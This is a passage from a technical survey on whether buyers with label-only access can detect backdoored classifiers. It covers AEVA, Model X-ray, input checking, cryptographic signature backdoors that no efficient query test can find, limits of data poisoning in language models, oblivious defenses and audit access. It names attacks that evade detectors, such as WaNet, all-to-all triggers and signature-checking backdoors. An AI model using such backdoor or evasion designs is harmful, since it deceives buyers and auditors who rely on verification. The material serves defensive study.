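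If backdoors are rare, a false-alarm rate of 4.6% means that most flagged models are clean. Suppose 1% of the models in a marketplace are infected and AEVA detects 91.7% of them, its average for CIFAR-10. Only about one in six of the models it flags would have a backdoor. A positive result would justify investigating the model further, but would not by itself prove that the vendor had cheated.

Using only labels, AEVA came close to the accuracy of detectors that can read the weights when the triggers were small patches and there was a single target class. Neural Cleanse, which searches for the smallest trigger for each class, was more accurate than AEVA in three of four comparisons on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny-ImageNet AEVA won three and tied one. DL-TND, another white-box detector, beat AEVA in all twelve comparisons, by 0.4 to 7.7 percentage points. AEVA used a very large number of labels to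 get these results.

### Maps of labels

*Model X-ray* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) draws two-dimensional maps of a model's labels and measures how much of each map belongs to each class. It does not estimate gradients or search for a trigger.

Three clean images, x₁, x₂ and x₃, define a flat plane through the space of all images. Model X-ray takes the differences x₂ − x₁ and x₃ − x₁ and turns them into two perpendicular directions of unit length, e₁ and e₂. Every point on the map is then an image of the form

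x₁ + a·e₁ + b·e₂,

with a and b as its coordinates. Model X-ray sends a grid of 100 by 100 such images to the model and colours each point by the label it gets. Twenty maps require 60 clean images and 200,000 queries. Unlike AEVA's cost, this number does not grow with the number of classes.

The map extends beyond the three images by five times the original range in each direction, so the rectangle around the images makes up less than 1% of the area. Most points are not recognizable pictures, and many have impossible pixel values. For example, if a pixel is 0.2 in x₁ and 0.8 in x₂, going five times the difference past x₂ gives 3.8, although the maximum is 1. A service that accepts only ordinary image files could not receive such a point unchanged. Clipping the values to the valid range would change the map and might weaken the test.

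Su and colleagues noticed that in backdoored models the target class often covers most of the map and surrounds the regions of the three clean images. They suggest that the backdoor creates shortcuts from every class to the target, and that images with the trigger lie unusually far from the decision boundary, which would make the target's region large.

They use two statistics to detect this pattern. One is the Rényi entropy,

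H = (1/(1 − α)) log Σ p_c^α,

where p_c is the share of the map labelled c. They set α to 10, which makes the largest share dominate the result. Ten equal shares give an entropy of 2.30. If one class has 80% and the others split the rest evenly, it is 0.25. Clean CIFAR-10 models averaged 1.08, which is roughly what a map gives when its largest class covers 38%. Low entropy is therefore suspicious.

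The other statistic is the share of the map that belongs to the classes of the three starting images. It averaged 0.18 for clean CIFAR-10 models and was usually lower for backdoored ones. The calculation leaves out any class that covers more than half the map, because the share would be misleadingly high if one of the starting images belonged to the target class. If a model fails the test and the attack has a single target, the class with the unusually large area is probably that target.

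Su and colleagues tried seven attacks on four combinations of dataset and network, with 20 clean models and 20 backdoored models per attack in each combination. The table gives the average AUC over the seven attacks, with the worst attack's AUC in brackets. Here AUC measures how reliably backdoored models look more suspicious than clean ones.

| Dataset | Entropy | Area of the three classes | Neural Cleanse |
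|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.890 (0.740) | 0.892 (0.747) | 0.768 (0.535) |
| GTSRB | 0.985 (0.942) | 0.978 (0.902) | 0.890 (0.661) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.911 (0.746) | 0.980 (0.900) | 0.874 (0.700) |
| ImageNet-10 | 0.879 (0.725) | 0.944 (0.878) | 0.872 (0.683) |

Model X-ray had a higher average than Neural Cleanse on every dataset, although Neural Cleanse had access to the weights. This doesn't mean Model X-ray is better than AEVA. Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 0.976 for solid patches on CIFAR-10 in AEVA's experiments and 0.881 in Model X-ray's, so the two sets of tests are not equally difficult.

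The buyer also has to choose a threshold, which AUC doesn't provide. An entropy of 0.9 could be normal for one dataset and suspicious for another. Su and colleagues found that, on the same dataset, clean models had similar values across network designs, and so did backdoored models. A threshold from one design may therefore work for another, but somebody must first train models on that dataset or a similar one. AEVA avoids most of this difficulty because it compares classes within each model, so the baseline comes from the model being tested.

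### Backdoors that leave a different trace

Both methods depend on a particular kind of shortcut, and an attacker who knows this can build a different kind. On Tiny-ImageNet's 64-by-64-pixel images, AEVA's accuracy stayed at 71.7% or more for triggers smaller than 14 by 14 pixels. With larger triggers it could not identify the infected class, because the perturbation no longer had a sharp peak. Its accuracy also fell when a class had several triggers, to 81.7% with two and 48.3% with three. Summing the five largest entries instead of using only the largest raised these rates to 93.3% and 88.3%. Infecting several classes defeats the outlier test, and on CIFAR-10 AEVA worked well only when fewer than three of the ten classes were infected.

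Guo and colleagues argue that such attacks are less practical because people can see a large trigger, and because many triggers or target classes reduce accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, infecting more than 14 classes reduced accuracy by about three percentage points. These arguments don't help the buyer much, because an automated system may process an image that nobody looks at, and a buyer without a clean copy cannot know that the model should have been three points more accurate.

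A trigger can also cover the whole image, as in blended attacks, which overlay a faint picture on the input. Su and colleagues report that Model X-ray misses these attacks, possibly because they do not create the same shortcut. Guo and colleagues exclude faint whole-image triggers from their main study, but found another sign of them. Very slight random noise changed the label of 67.8% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images in a ResNet-44 trained with such a trigger, compared with 0.2% in a clean network. A buyer could check for this with a few dozen queries. But the result comes from one network design, and other training methods might make the backdoored model less sensitive to noise.

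Newer attacks make the trigger depend on the image. WaNet bends each image slightly, so the same warp changes different pixels by different amounts, and LIRA uses a trained generator to add faint noise tailored to each image. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) tested AEVA against both. AEVA was close to random guessing on WaNet and did better on LIRA, which tends to leave some fixed patterns that work on any image. AEVA's developers had reported success with "dynamic" triggers, but these were three scattered pixel patterns, much closer to the patches AEVA was built for than to a warp, and were tested on only ten models.

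WaNet makes the three clean classes cover a larger part of Model X-ray's map than they do for a clean model, although the method relies on backdoors making that part smaller. A buyer who flags only small areas would therefore judge the backdoored model to be especially safe. Flagging unusually large areas too would catch it, but would probably increase false alarms.

All-to-all attacks give every class its own target, for example by shifting each label to the next one in the list. No class then stands out, so AEVA's outlier test fails, as Popovic and colleagues point out. Model X-ray does somewhat better. With solid patches and all ten CIFAR-10 classes infected, its area statistic had an AUC of 0.746, though entropy scored 0.423, which is worse than guessing. Even the detector in *Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which reads the model's confidence in every class,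 struggles with all-to-all backdoors.

Popovic and colleagues' detector, DeBackdoor, distinguished clean from backdoored models perfectly in the WaNet and LIRA tests, including the all-to-all versions. It uses class probabilities and needs a general description of the type of trigger to search for. The probabilities appear to matter, because detection became significantly worse when the researchers adjusted the detector's objective to behave more like a count of changed labels. They deliberately shortened the search in that experiment, so a longer one might have recovered some of the loss.

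Some backdoors have no added pattern. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who add unrelated natural images to one class during training, so that the model assigns photographs of a certain landmark, for example, to an unrelated class. AEVA may miss such a backdoor because it looks for a small change that sends ordinary images to the target class, and the backdoor need not create one. Berta's team compares the suspect model with a pool of clean and poisoned models trained on the same data with the same recipe. The buyer considered here knows neither the data nor the recipe, so cannot do the same. Other backdoors may be undetectable by any efficient query test, as discussed later.

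Clean models can have shortcuts too. Popovic and colleagues found that a ten-by-ten patch can fool even a clean MNIST classifier nearly every time, because it is large enough to change one digit into another. Most other digits are easy to turn into an 8, and whenever the detector guessed the wrong target class on MNIST, it guessed 8. Finding such a patch reveals a weakness but doesn't show that anyone planted it.

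### Checking inputs as they arrive

A buyer who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor can instead check each input before acting on its label. *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this with top-1 labels and at most about 30 clean images.

They copy part of the suspicious input z into each of n clean images xᵢ and measure how often the label follows it:

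r = (1/n) Σ 1{M(z) = M(paste(U_z, xᵢ))}.

U_z is the copied part, and the expression in braces equals 1 when the two labels match and 0 otherwise. A trigger usually determines the label of every image it is copied onto, while a small piece of an ordinary photograph seldom does. Copying in the other direction, from the centre of a clean image to the centre of z, helps with triggers near the edge. If the label doesn't change, something in the remaining border may be controlling it. A separate measure adds random noise to z, which is useful for triggers with no fixed location, such as WaNet's.

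The method uses 16 sizes of central region and 16 levels of noise. With 30 clean images, the two directions of copying and the noise test take 3 × 16 × 30 = 1,440 queries for each input. A buyer who checks only a few important decisions needs fewer queries than AEVA does, but checking every input to a system that processes thousands of images an hour would take millions of queries an hour.

The method assumes that the model has a backdoor and tests only whether a given input activates it. Huang and colleagues show why that assumption matters, using two other input checkers, TeCo and SCALE-UP. On a model with a solid-patch backdoor, the checkers separated triggered from ordinary inputs with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.79. On a clean model, the AUCs were 0.45 and 0.51. Results near 0.5 are expected there because the trigger does nothing in a clean model, but a buyer who uses such a checker on a clean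 model may reject many legitimate inputs for no benefit.

If a checker flags an input, the buyer has a candidate trigger, which AEVA and Model X-ray lack. The buyer can paste the suspicious region onto 40 ordinary images from different classes and count how many receive the same label. If nearly all do, and the region contains no object that would justify the label, those 40 queries provide stronger evidence of a backdoor than any AEVA peak or Model X-ray map.

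## The case that label queries cannot rule out a backdoor

AEVA and Model X-ray look for a backdoor's effects on inputs without the trigger, but a backdoor can work without causing any. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, if secure digital signatures exist, whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient verifier can detect by querying it.

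In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for loan decisions. The bank tests the model on held-out applications and finds it accurate. But the firm can run a side business altering a few minor details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan.

### Three definitions

Goldwasser and her co-authors define a backdoor as a pair of programs. One trains a model and also produces a secret key. The other uses the key to change an input very slightly so that the model gives it a different label.

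A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test that only sends queries can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. Write A for the test, h for the honest model and h̃ for the backdoored one. The definition requires that

|P(A flags h̃) − P(A flags h)|

be negligible. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n³, where n is a security parameter that the attacker can raise by using longer keys. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in n.

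A backdoor is white-box undetectable if the same holds for tests that can read the whole model, including its weights and architecture.

A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing triggered inputs does not help someone without the key make new ones. The definition is comparative because most classifiers already have adversarial examples that people can find without a key. Someone who can request triggered versions of any inputs must be only slightly better, if at all, at finding new inputs that fool the model than someone who cannot.

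### Why an efficient verifier finds no difference

In a digital signature scheme, the holder of a private key can sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. Without the private key, nobody can produce a new valid signature in a reasonable time, even after seeing many signed messages.

The backdoored model gives the same output as the original unless the input contains a valid signature from the attacker. A verifier who found an input on which the two models differ would therefore have forged a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no verifier can do this efficiently.

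A verifier that never finds such an input can't distinguish the two models, just as it can't detect weight changes that leave every label unchanged. But a backdoor does change some labels, and the attacker can produce the inputs that trigger those changes at will.

Asking for scores instead of labels would not help. The proof covers models that return a number between −1 and 1, and the backdoored model returns exactly the same number as the original on any input without a valid signature.

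The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved this, but much of modern cryptography would fail if it were false. The input must also be long enough to hold a signature. A classifier that takes 20 yes-or-no answers has only 1,048,576 possible inputs, so a verifier with a reference model could try them all. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 24,576 bits, which is more than enough for some common signatures of 512 bits.

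### Rare inputs can still be easy to find

Suppose a fraction 2⁻¹²⁸ of all possible inputs activates the backdoor. Each random query has that chance of finding one, and the chance that at least one of q queries succeeds cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. It is therefore at most

q × 2⁻¹²⁸.

Since 2¹²⁸ is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, a verifier that sent a billion random queries a second for ten billion years would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of triggering the backdoor.

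This calculation doesn't cover a verifier who chooses queries cleverly. Suppose a backdoor activates when 128 particular pixels of a black-and-white image are all white. Only one such image in 2¹²⁸ activates it, but a verifier can do so with a single all-white image. The patches that AEVA detects are even rarer. A four-by-four colour patch has 16 × 3 × 8 = 384 bits, so only one random image in 2³⁸⁴ contains it exactly in a given place. AEVA can still find the target class because a trained network also responds to approximate versions of the patch. It uses labels near the decision boundary to work out which changes move an image towards that class.

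An almost valid signature leaves the model's output unchanged, so the verifier can't reach a valid one by improving a guess step by step. Assuming the signature scheme is secure, the verifier also can't calculate a valid signature from the public key.

A secret can sometimes protect a backdoor from clever queries even without this assumption. If the verifier knows nothing about the secret and every failed query returns the original model's answer, the verifier learns almost nothing from failures about where to look next. Goldwasser and her co-authors first describe a simple backdoor of this kind, which uses a secret checksum instead of a signature. But anyone who reads the model or collects enough triggered inputs can learn to activate it. With the signature version, even a verifier who has the backdoored model's full description cannot find an input on which that model differs from the original.

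### What this means for the earlier tests

A signature backdoor does not change the scores of unsigned inputs, so even a fingerprint at an exact ten-way tie keeps its label. Comparing against a reference model does not help, because the provider's model returns the expected label every time. In the formula 1 − (1 − p)^s, the flip rate p is effectively zero for any test the verifier can construct, so more queries make no difference.

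Accuracy estimates remain correct, because the backdoored model is as accurate as the original on ordinary inputs. The verifier can also still identify the model from its mistakes. But the verifier learns nothing from either result about how the model behaves on signed inputs.

The detection rates of AEVA and similar methods apply only to the kinds of backdoor researchers tested them on. Such a detector flags a model with a signature backdoor exactly as often as it flags the clean original. Suppose a buyer believes that 1% of the models on sale have a common backdoor and 0.1% have a signature backdoor. If a model passes a detector as accurate as AEVA was on CIFAR-10, the chance that it has a common backdoor falls from 1% to about 0.09%, while the chance that it has a signature backdoor stays at about 0.1%.

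Checking inputs as they arrive also becomes harder. Fu and colleagues do this by copying parts of each input onto clean images, but in the construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, a signature is valid only for the input that the attacker signed. A signature copied into another image would almost certainly fail to activate the backdoor, so the check would probably accept the triggered input as harmless.

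### When the verifier can read the weights

The signature backdoor is black-box undetectable for every kind of classifier, but not white-box undetectable. Someone who inspects the model may notice the part that checks signatures, but they still could not make a triggered input.

Goldwasser and her co-authors prove white-box undetectability only for two narrow classes of model. Both are networks with one hidden layer of fixed random weights, so training sets only the output weights.

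- Random Fourier feature networks use cosine functions in the hidden layer. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard even for quantum computers.
- Random ReLU networks use ReLU neurons in the hidden layer. The proof assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern hidden in random data.

In these constructions, the attacker runs the standard training algorithm on honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. A verifier who has the weights and all the training data still cannot efficiently distinguish the resulting model from an honest one. If the bank demanded proof that the firm ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, that proof would not rule out a backdoor unless it also covered the source of the random numbers.

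These backdoors are easy to replicate, though, because the attacker activates them by adding the same secret pattern to any input. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover the pattern and reuse it. Goldwasser et al. left open whether a backdoor can be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable in a natural training method, and whether a backdoor hidden in the initial random weights would survive the gradient descent that trains ordinary deep networks.

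### A working version for images

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) turned the signature backdoor into a working attack on image classifiers. A signature checker runs alongside an unmodified network and replaces the network's answer when an image contains a valid signature. The paper also uses this mechanism for legitimate purposes, such as proving who owns a model, restricting its use to authorised people and finding out which user leaked it.

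This shows that an attacker can build such a backdoor with existing tools and without retraining the network. The practical version is no harder to detect than the backdoor in the 2022 theorem, and in some ways it is weaker. The checker is a separate component, so it is hidden only from people who cannot inspect the system. But in the attack that Ngo et al. describe, the trainer gives the finished model to the customer, who could look inside, so the attack succeeds only if the customer tests nothing but accuracy.

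The claim that the backdoor is non-replicable is also doubtful for images. In the proof, an input is a signed message plus its signature, but in the image version the signature does not cover the whole picture. Someone who obtained one triggered image could probably copy its hidden data into other images without forging a signature.

Ngo and his co-authors overstate the threat when they describe the attack as impossible to prevent under standard assumptions. Compressing or slightly blurring every image before classification would probably disable the attack, because the hidden data must survive unchanged. An attacker who expected this could try to make the data more robust.

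### Attackers with less control

The signature theorem assumes an attacker who can modify the model directly, as a vendor that trains the model or a dishonest host can. An attacker who can only add bad examples to the training data is weaker, because the network has to learn the trigger from those examples.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this requirement rules out installing the backdoor by data poisoning alone. Suppose the rule that decides which inputs are triggers reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training installs the rule, the training procedure is an efficient way to learn it. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run that procedure and recover the rule. So if no efficient procedure can learn the rule from examples, poisoning can't install it.

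Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the attacker used one of two secret rules to define the triggers. Under the easy rule, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the poisoned models distinguished new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and a defender trained on the same amount of data reached 85% to 93%. The hard rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights. The poisoned models fitted 82% to 87% of their training examples, but on new inputs both they and the defender stayed at about 50%, the same as guessing.

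The proof does not completely rule out a signature backdoor planted by poisoning. A party can learn to recognise valid signatures without being able to make them, and the proof requires only that the defender could learn to recognise them too. But ordinary training failed to learn a much simpler rule, which suggests that it is very unlikely to learn a signature check from examples.

The result is also of limited use to a buyer with top-1 access, because Kaneko's defender can read the weights, has labelled examples of triggers, and has to reconstruct the rule of a known backdoor rather than detect one. Here, the result mainly helps narrow down who could plant an undetectable backdoor.

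Many of the changes that worry owners, such as compression to save money, do not involve backdoors. The theorem does not weaken the evidence that fingerprints detect these cruder changes.

### Catching a trigger in use

The 2022 theorem concerns a verifier who has to judge a model without having seen a trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who is given one input and must decide whether it activates a backdoor. In this game, the attacker first chooses an original function f with two possible labels. The trigger x* is then drawn at random, and the attacker chooses a new function f* that gives x* a different label but disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to tell which.

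With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the available functions can assign every possible combination of labels. If d is a million, the defender can do this when the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in a million. Rarer triggers are therefore easier to catch, unlike in the earlier query tests.

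The defender uses the suspicious model to label a random sample of inputs, predicts the label of the input in question from that labeled sample, and compares the prediction with the model's answer. It repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. When a backdoor affects very few inputs, most samples contain none of them, so the predictions follow the original function. Christiano and his co-authors allow the defender to read the model, but this strategy needs only its labels.

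The defender can also do this efficiently for functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, but not for the much larger class of all programs of reasonable size. The proof of this negative result uses obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently distinguish it from another scrambled program of similar size with the same behaviour. If secure obfuscation and one-way functions exist, an efficient defender who has the program's complete code and the trigger itself can do little better than guess. This is a much stronger negative result for white-box verifiers than the signature theorem, but it concerns programs in general, not networks produced by ordinary training.

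Christiano and colleagues found a defence for decision trees that requires no learning and takes no longer than classifying one input. A decision tree labels an input by applying a series of yes-or-no tests. The defence counts the tests applied to the input, because a backdoor that affects very few inputs must be at the end of an unusually long series. It requires access to the tree, and the proof assumes that every input is equally likely.

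The positive results depend on the trigger being chosen at random. If the attacker could choose both the original function and the trigger, the game would be symmetrical, and the defender might be unable to tell which function was the original. The guarantee therefore does not cover signature backdoors, whose triggers the attacker constructs.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer who can disable any backdoor may not need to know whether the model has one. Further training does not reliably disable backdoors. Ordinary training inputs never activate the signature check, so in most versions they produce no gradient that would change it. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a malicious trainer can rewrite any network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

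One proposed defense is to run the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average its numerical outputs. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's change to the input, the average is almost the same with and without that change. But the attacker may know how much noise the buyer uses and prepare triggers that still work despite it, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

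Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, avoid this problem by not querying the model near the suspicious input. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs even if no one can see them. Suppose the correct output is a linear function of the input. To find the output for an input x*, the buyer picks two other points on a line through x*, chosen so that each on its own looks like a random ordinary input. If the model returns 3 at distance 1 along the line from x* and 5 at distance 2, the output at x* should be 1, whatever the model returns there. An accurate model is probably right at both points, and the attacker could not predict which points the buyer would use. Repeating the procedure and taking the median removes the effect of occasional wrong answers.

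The number of queries does not depend on the number of values in the input, but the required precision does. The two points are usually far from x*, so extending the line back to it magnifies small errors. To guarantee an error of at most δ on an input with n values, the basic method needs the model to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. For an input with 3,072 values and an allowed error of 0.01, the model must be accurate to within about 0.00000016. A similar method works for polynomials, but the errors grow much faster.

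These methods need numerical outputs. For models that return one of two labels, *Oblivious Defense* instead builds a complete new model. This method applies when the inputs are random strings of +1s and −1s and the correct label is close to a weighted sum of patterns. Each pattern is the product of some of the string's entries, and each weight is above some minimum. The buyer queries the model to find the patterns, then estimates their weights from new examples with trusted labels. Every sufficiently accurate model contains the same important patterns, so the attacker has essentially no influence on the result.

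This covers some useful functions, such as shallow decision trees. If the depth of the tree grows with the logarithm of n, the number of inputs, the method takes polynomial time, while researchers conjecture that learning from random examples alone takes longer. But the model's error rate must be at most on the order of 1/n², which is about one in 10,000 for 100 inputs. The buyer can check the error rate with labelled examples, but often has to assume that the correct labels follow the mathematical form the method requires. Nobody has shown that this holds for photographs of animals or traffic signs, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence for real-world models.

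A buyer with many unlabelled inputs can remove a signature backdoor more simply, using only top-1 access. The buyer labels these inputs with the model and trains a new model on the results. If none of the inputs contains a valid signature, the labels are exactly those the clean original would have given, so the new model is the same as one trained on the original's labels and does not contain the backdoor. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge the same effect as a weakness of their ownership mark, which does not protect against someone who trains a copy on the model's predictions.

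The copy will probably be somewhat less accurate than the original, and it may learn any flaw that shows up in ordinary labels. The buyer must also collect the inputs independently, because a dishonest vendor could include signed inputs in any data it supplied.

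## The case for asking for scores, gradients, weights or other evidence

Labels reveal little partly because the provider withholds the rest of what the network computes. A regulator, a large customer or a buyer with a strong contract may be able to demand scores, gradients or weights. How much each adds depends on the task. With the weights, a verifier can answer some integrity questions immediately but may still miss a backdoor. Scores help most with ordinary inputs, whose labels rarely change.

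### Comparing files instead of answers

An owner who can read the deployed weights can test their integrity without querying the model. The owner computes the SHA-256 hash of the deployed file and compares it with the hash of the original. Nobody knows a practical way to produce two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match means in practice that the files are identical. This check catches a lightly retrained last layer, which took about 1,900 ordinary inputs to detect from labels in the comparison by Hoque and colleagues. It also catches reordered neurons, which cannot be detected from labels or scores.

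A hash check on the weights can be too strict. Saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash, and so does an 8-bit conversion that the owner has approved. The two parties therefore have to agree on the exact file beforehand, or the owner has to load both files and compare the numbers in them.

A matching hash proves that two files are identical, but not that the model is safe. If a vendor planted a backdoor before publishing the hash, every faithful copy contains the backdoor and passes the check. A buyer who never had a trusted original learns only that the vendor delivered the file it advertised.

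A correct file also doesn't show which model answers the queries, because a dishonest provider can store the original and run something else. *Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) lists the protections on five commercial machine-learning services, including signed models, version control and checks on software containers, and concludes that they mainly verify a model before deployment and leave a gap once it is running. Secure hardware can narrow the gap by measuring the model it loads and signing a statement about it, but this requires trust in the hardware's maker. A provider can also publish a commitment, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them, and attach to each answer a cryptographic proof that those weights produced it. These proofs add a great deal of computation for a large network.

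Without either, a verifier who has the weights can run the model privately and compare its labels with the provider's. This is still a label test, but the verifier has a reference model and can use its gradients to craft fingerprints.

### Seeing a change before the label flips

Any change in the weights that affects the model's output on an input shifts its scores, but the label changes only when another class takes first place. Suppose tampering with a two-class classifier shifts the difference between its logits by a normally distributed amount with a typical size of 0.1. The table gives the chance that the verifier sees a different answer.

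| Original probability of the first class | Label only | Probability to two decimals | Probability to four decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 84% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | almost 0% | 79% | 99.8% |
| 0.999 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 62% |

At a probability of 0.75, the logits differ by 1.10, so the label flips only if the shift is eleven times its typical size. A shift of 0.027 is enough to change the second decimal of the probability. At 0.999, the softmax function is nearly flat, so the same shift in the logits barely affects the probability.

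Scores therefore add much less for a verifier who can already craft inputs on the decision boundary. With three independent boundary inputs, the verifier detects this change from labels alone 87.5% of the time, slightly more often than with one input and a probability given to two decimals. For a verifier who has only ordinary inputs, scores raise the chance of detection from almost zero to good, so they can partly replace the white-box access that most fingerprinting methods need for preparation.

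Scores don't remove the need to trust the provider, who can return the original model's scores as easily as its labels. Harmless changes, such as different hardware, can also cause small differences in the fourth decimal, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance, which loses part of the advantage of using scores.

### Searching for a trigger with gradients

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which both AEVA and Model X-ray used for comparison, shows how gradients help in a search for backdoors. It starts from the idea that a backdoor makes one class unusually easy to reach. For each class, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign nearly all clean images to that class.

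The search starts with an arbitrary mask and pattern and applies them to a batch of clean images. One backward pass then computes how the loss would change with each number in the mask and pattern. The program adjusts all the numbers by a small step to reduce the loss plus a penalty on the size of the mask, then repeats. It raises the penalty while the patch still works on almost every image and lowers it when the patch starts to fail.

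After doing this for every class, Neural Cleanse looks for an unusually small mask, for example one of 10 pixels when the other classes need 40 to 62. It measures how unusual a mask is with the anomaly index that AEVA later applied to its adversarial peaks. Wang and his co-authors treat an index above 2 as a sign that the model is infected.

The buyer also gets an approximate trigger, which AEVA does not provide. With write access to the weights, the buyer can add this trigger to correctly labelled images and retrain the model to ignore it.

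A buyer without gradients has to estimate them. With exact scores, the buyer can raise one number in an image slightly, measure how much the target class's score changes, and divide that change by the size of the increase. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, so one complete gradient takes 3,073 queries, including one for the unchanged image. Rounding the scores makes this harder, because a change smaller than half a unit in the last decimal place usually disappears.

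From labels alone, AEVA can estimate the gradient only roughly, and only near the decision boundary. Scores clearly help elsewhere. If a random patch raises the target's probability from 0.001 to 0.002, a buyer with precise scores can see the improvement even though the label hasn't changed.

How much white-box access affects the final verdict depends on the detector. The white-box detector DL-TND beat AEVA, which uses only labels, in every comparison, but by less than eight percentage points. Model X-ray, also using only labels, did better on average than Neural Cleanse, which uses gradients. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, in two narrow classes of network, some backdoors escape detection even when the weights are inspected. For ordinary patch triggers, then, the main benefit of gradients may be a much more efficient search and a trigger the buyer can examine, rather than a higher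 detection rate.

### Why auditors ask for more than queries

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the general argument for deeper access. An auditor who can only send queries finds only the failures those queries trigger, and cannot easily infer from them how the system will behave in other cases or which component caused a failure. For example, a filter may block the auditor's test inputs while the model behind it still has the flaw they test for.

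With white-box access, auditors can use gradients to look for inputs that cause failures, study the network's internal activations, and fine-tune the model to see whether it has abilities that don't appear in its normal answers. Casper and his co-authors also ask for "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. This information could settle questions that are hard to answer even with the weights, such as whether the developer trained on the test set.

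Developers object that weights are valuable and easy to copy. A leak can't be undone, and each additional auditor makes one more likely. Someone with stolen weights can also design attacks on the deployed model or remove its safeguards. The training data may contain private information.

Casper and his co-authors reply that developers can give auditors access without handing over a copy of the model. A developer can run the auditor's programs on its own servers and return the results, or invite auditors to a secure site, and contracts can include penalties for leaks. These measures address much of the security objection, but if the developer runs the programs, the auditor has to trust it not to run them on a different model. An on-site inspection gives the auditor more control over which files the programs use.

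The argument for asking for more than top-1 predictions is strongest for open-ended audits of large systems, where nobody knows in advance what might be wrong. It is weaker when an owner only wants to know whether a host has replaced a model, because a few good fingerprints can often show this if the host does not recognise them.

### An audit that found planted flaws from scores

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) provides some evidence that an auditor can learn a lot about a model from queries that return scores. The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI. It could run calculations and query a clinical model for predictions, but it could not see that model's weights. The predictions were log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which contain the same information as the probability p, so the auditor had access to scores.

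Liu and Yang trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial. Each model used 25 facts about a patient to predict either death within six months or the broader outcome of death or dependency. Liu and Yang then made three flawed copies of each model. One copy underestimated risk for one subgroup, one reversed the effect of a risk factor, and one had a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

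The language model audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which had flaws. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the evidence amounts to 23 successes in 24 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. It missed only the weakest of the reversed risk factors. A conventional program that Liu and Yang wrote for these three kinds of flaw found all 24.

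The audit reports were much less reliable as lists of faults. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of those that failed were real but small effects, but 15% of the 1,089 were not in the model. On the clean models, 21 of 24 runs reported at least one problem, so a verifier who treated any reported problem as proof of a flaw would have rejected nearly all of them. However, 68 of the 69 successful runs listed the planted flaw first.

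Liu and Yang also repeated the audit with access to the weights of two clean neural networks. They used R², which is 1 for a perfect match, to measure how well a simple formula written by the language model reproduced each network's predictions. The average was 0.951 with weights and 0.947 without, so the weights made almost no difference. But neither network had a planted flaw, so the experiment doesn't show whether weights help an auditor find one. A model with 25 inputs is also far easier to explore through queries than an image classifier with thousands.

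Having only labels would have made the task much harder. The subgroup flaw lowers the log-odds by 1.0, which turns a 30% predicted risk of death into 14%. If the service reports only whether death is more likely than not, the answer is "no" in both cases. The label changes only for patients whose original risk was between 50% and 73%, and most patients in the trial had a much lower risk of dying. An auditor could still find the flaw by varying a patient's details until the label flipped and comparing the flipping points, but this takes many more queries.

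### Rebuilding a network from its labels

The strongest argument against requiring weights is that a verifier can, in principle, learn everything about a network's behaviour from its labels. If the verifier can reconstruct the network from queries, it can run any white-box test on the reconstruction.

In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe what they call the first attack that can, in theory, extract a functionally equivalent copy of a model from its top-1 labels alone. The copy's raw output would equal the original's multiplied by the same positive constant for every input, so the two models would always give the same label.

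As long as no ReLU neuron switches between active and inactive (an output of zero), the whole network reduces to a linear formula,

f(x) = Γ · x + B,

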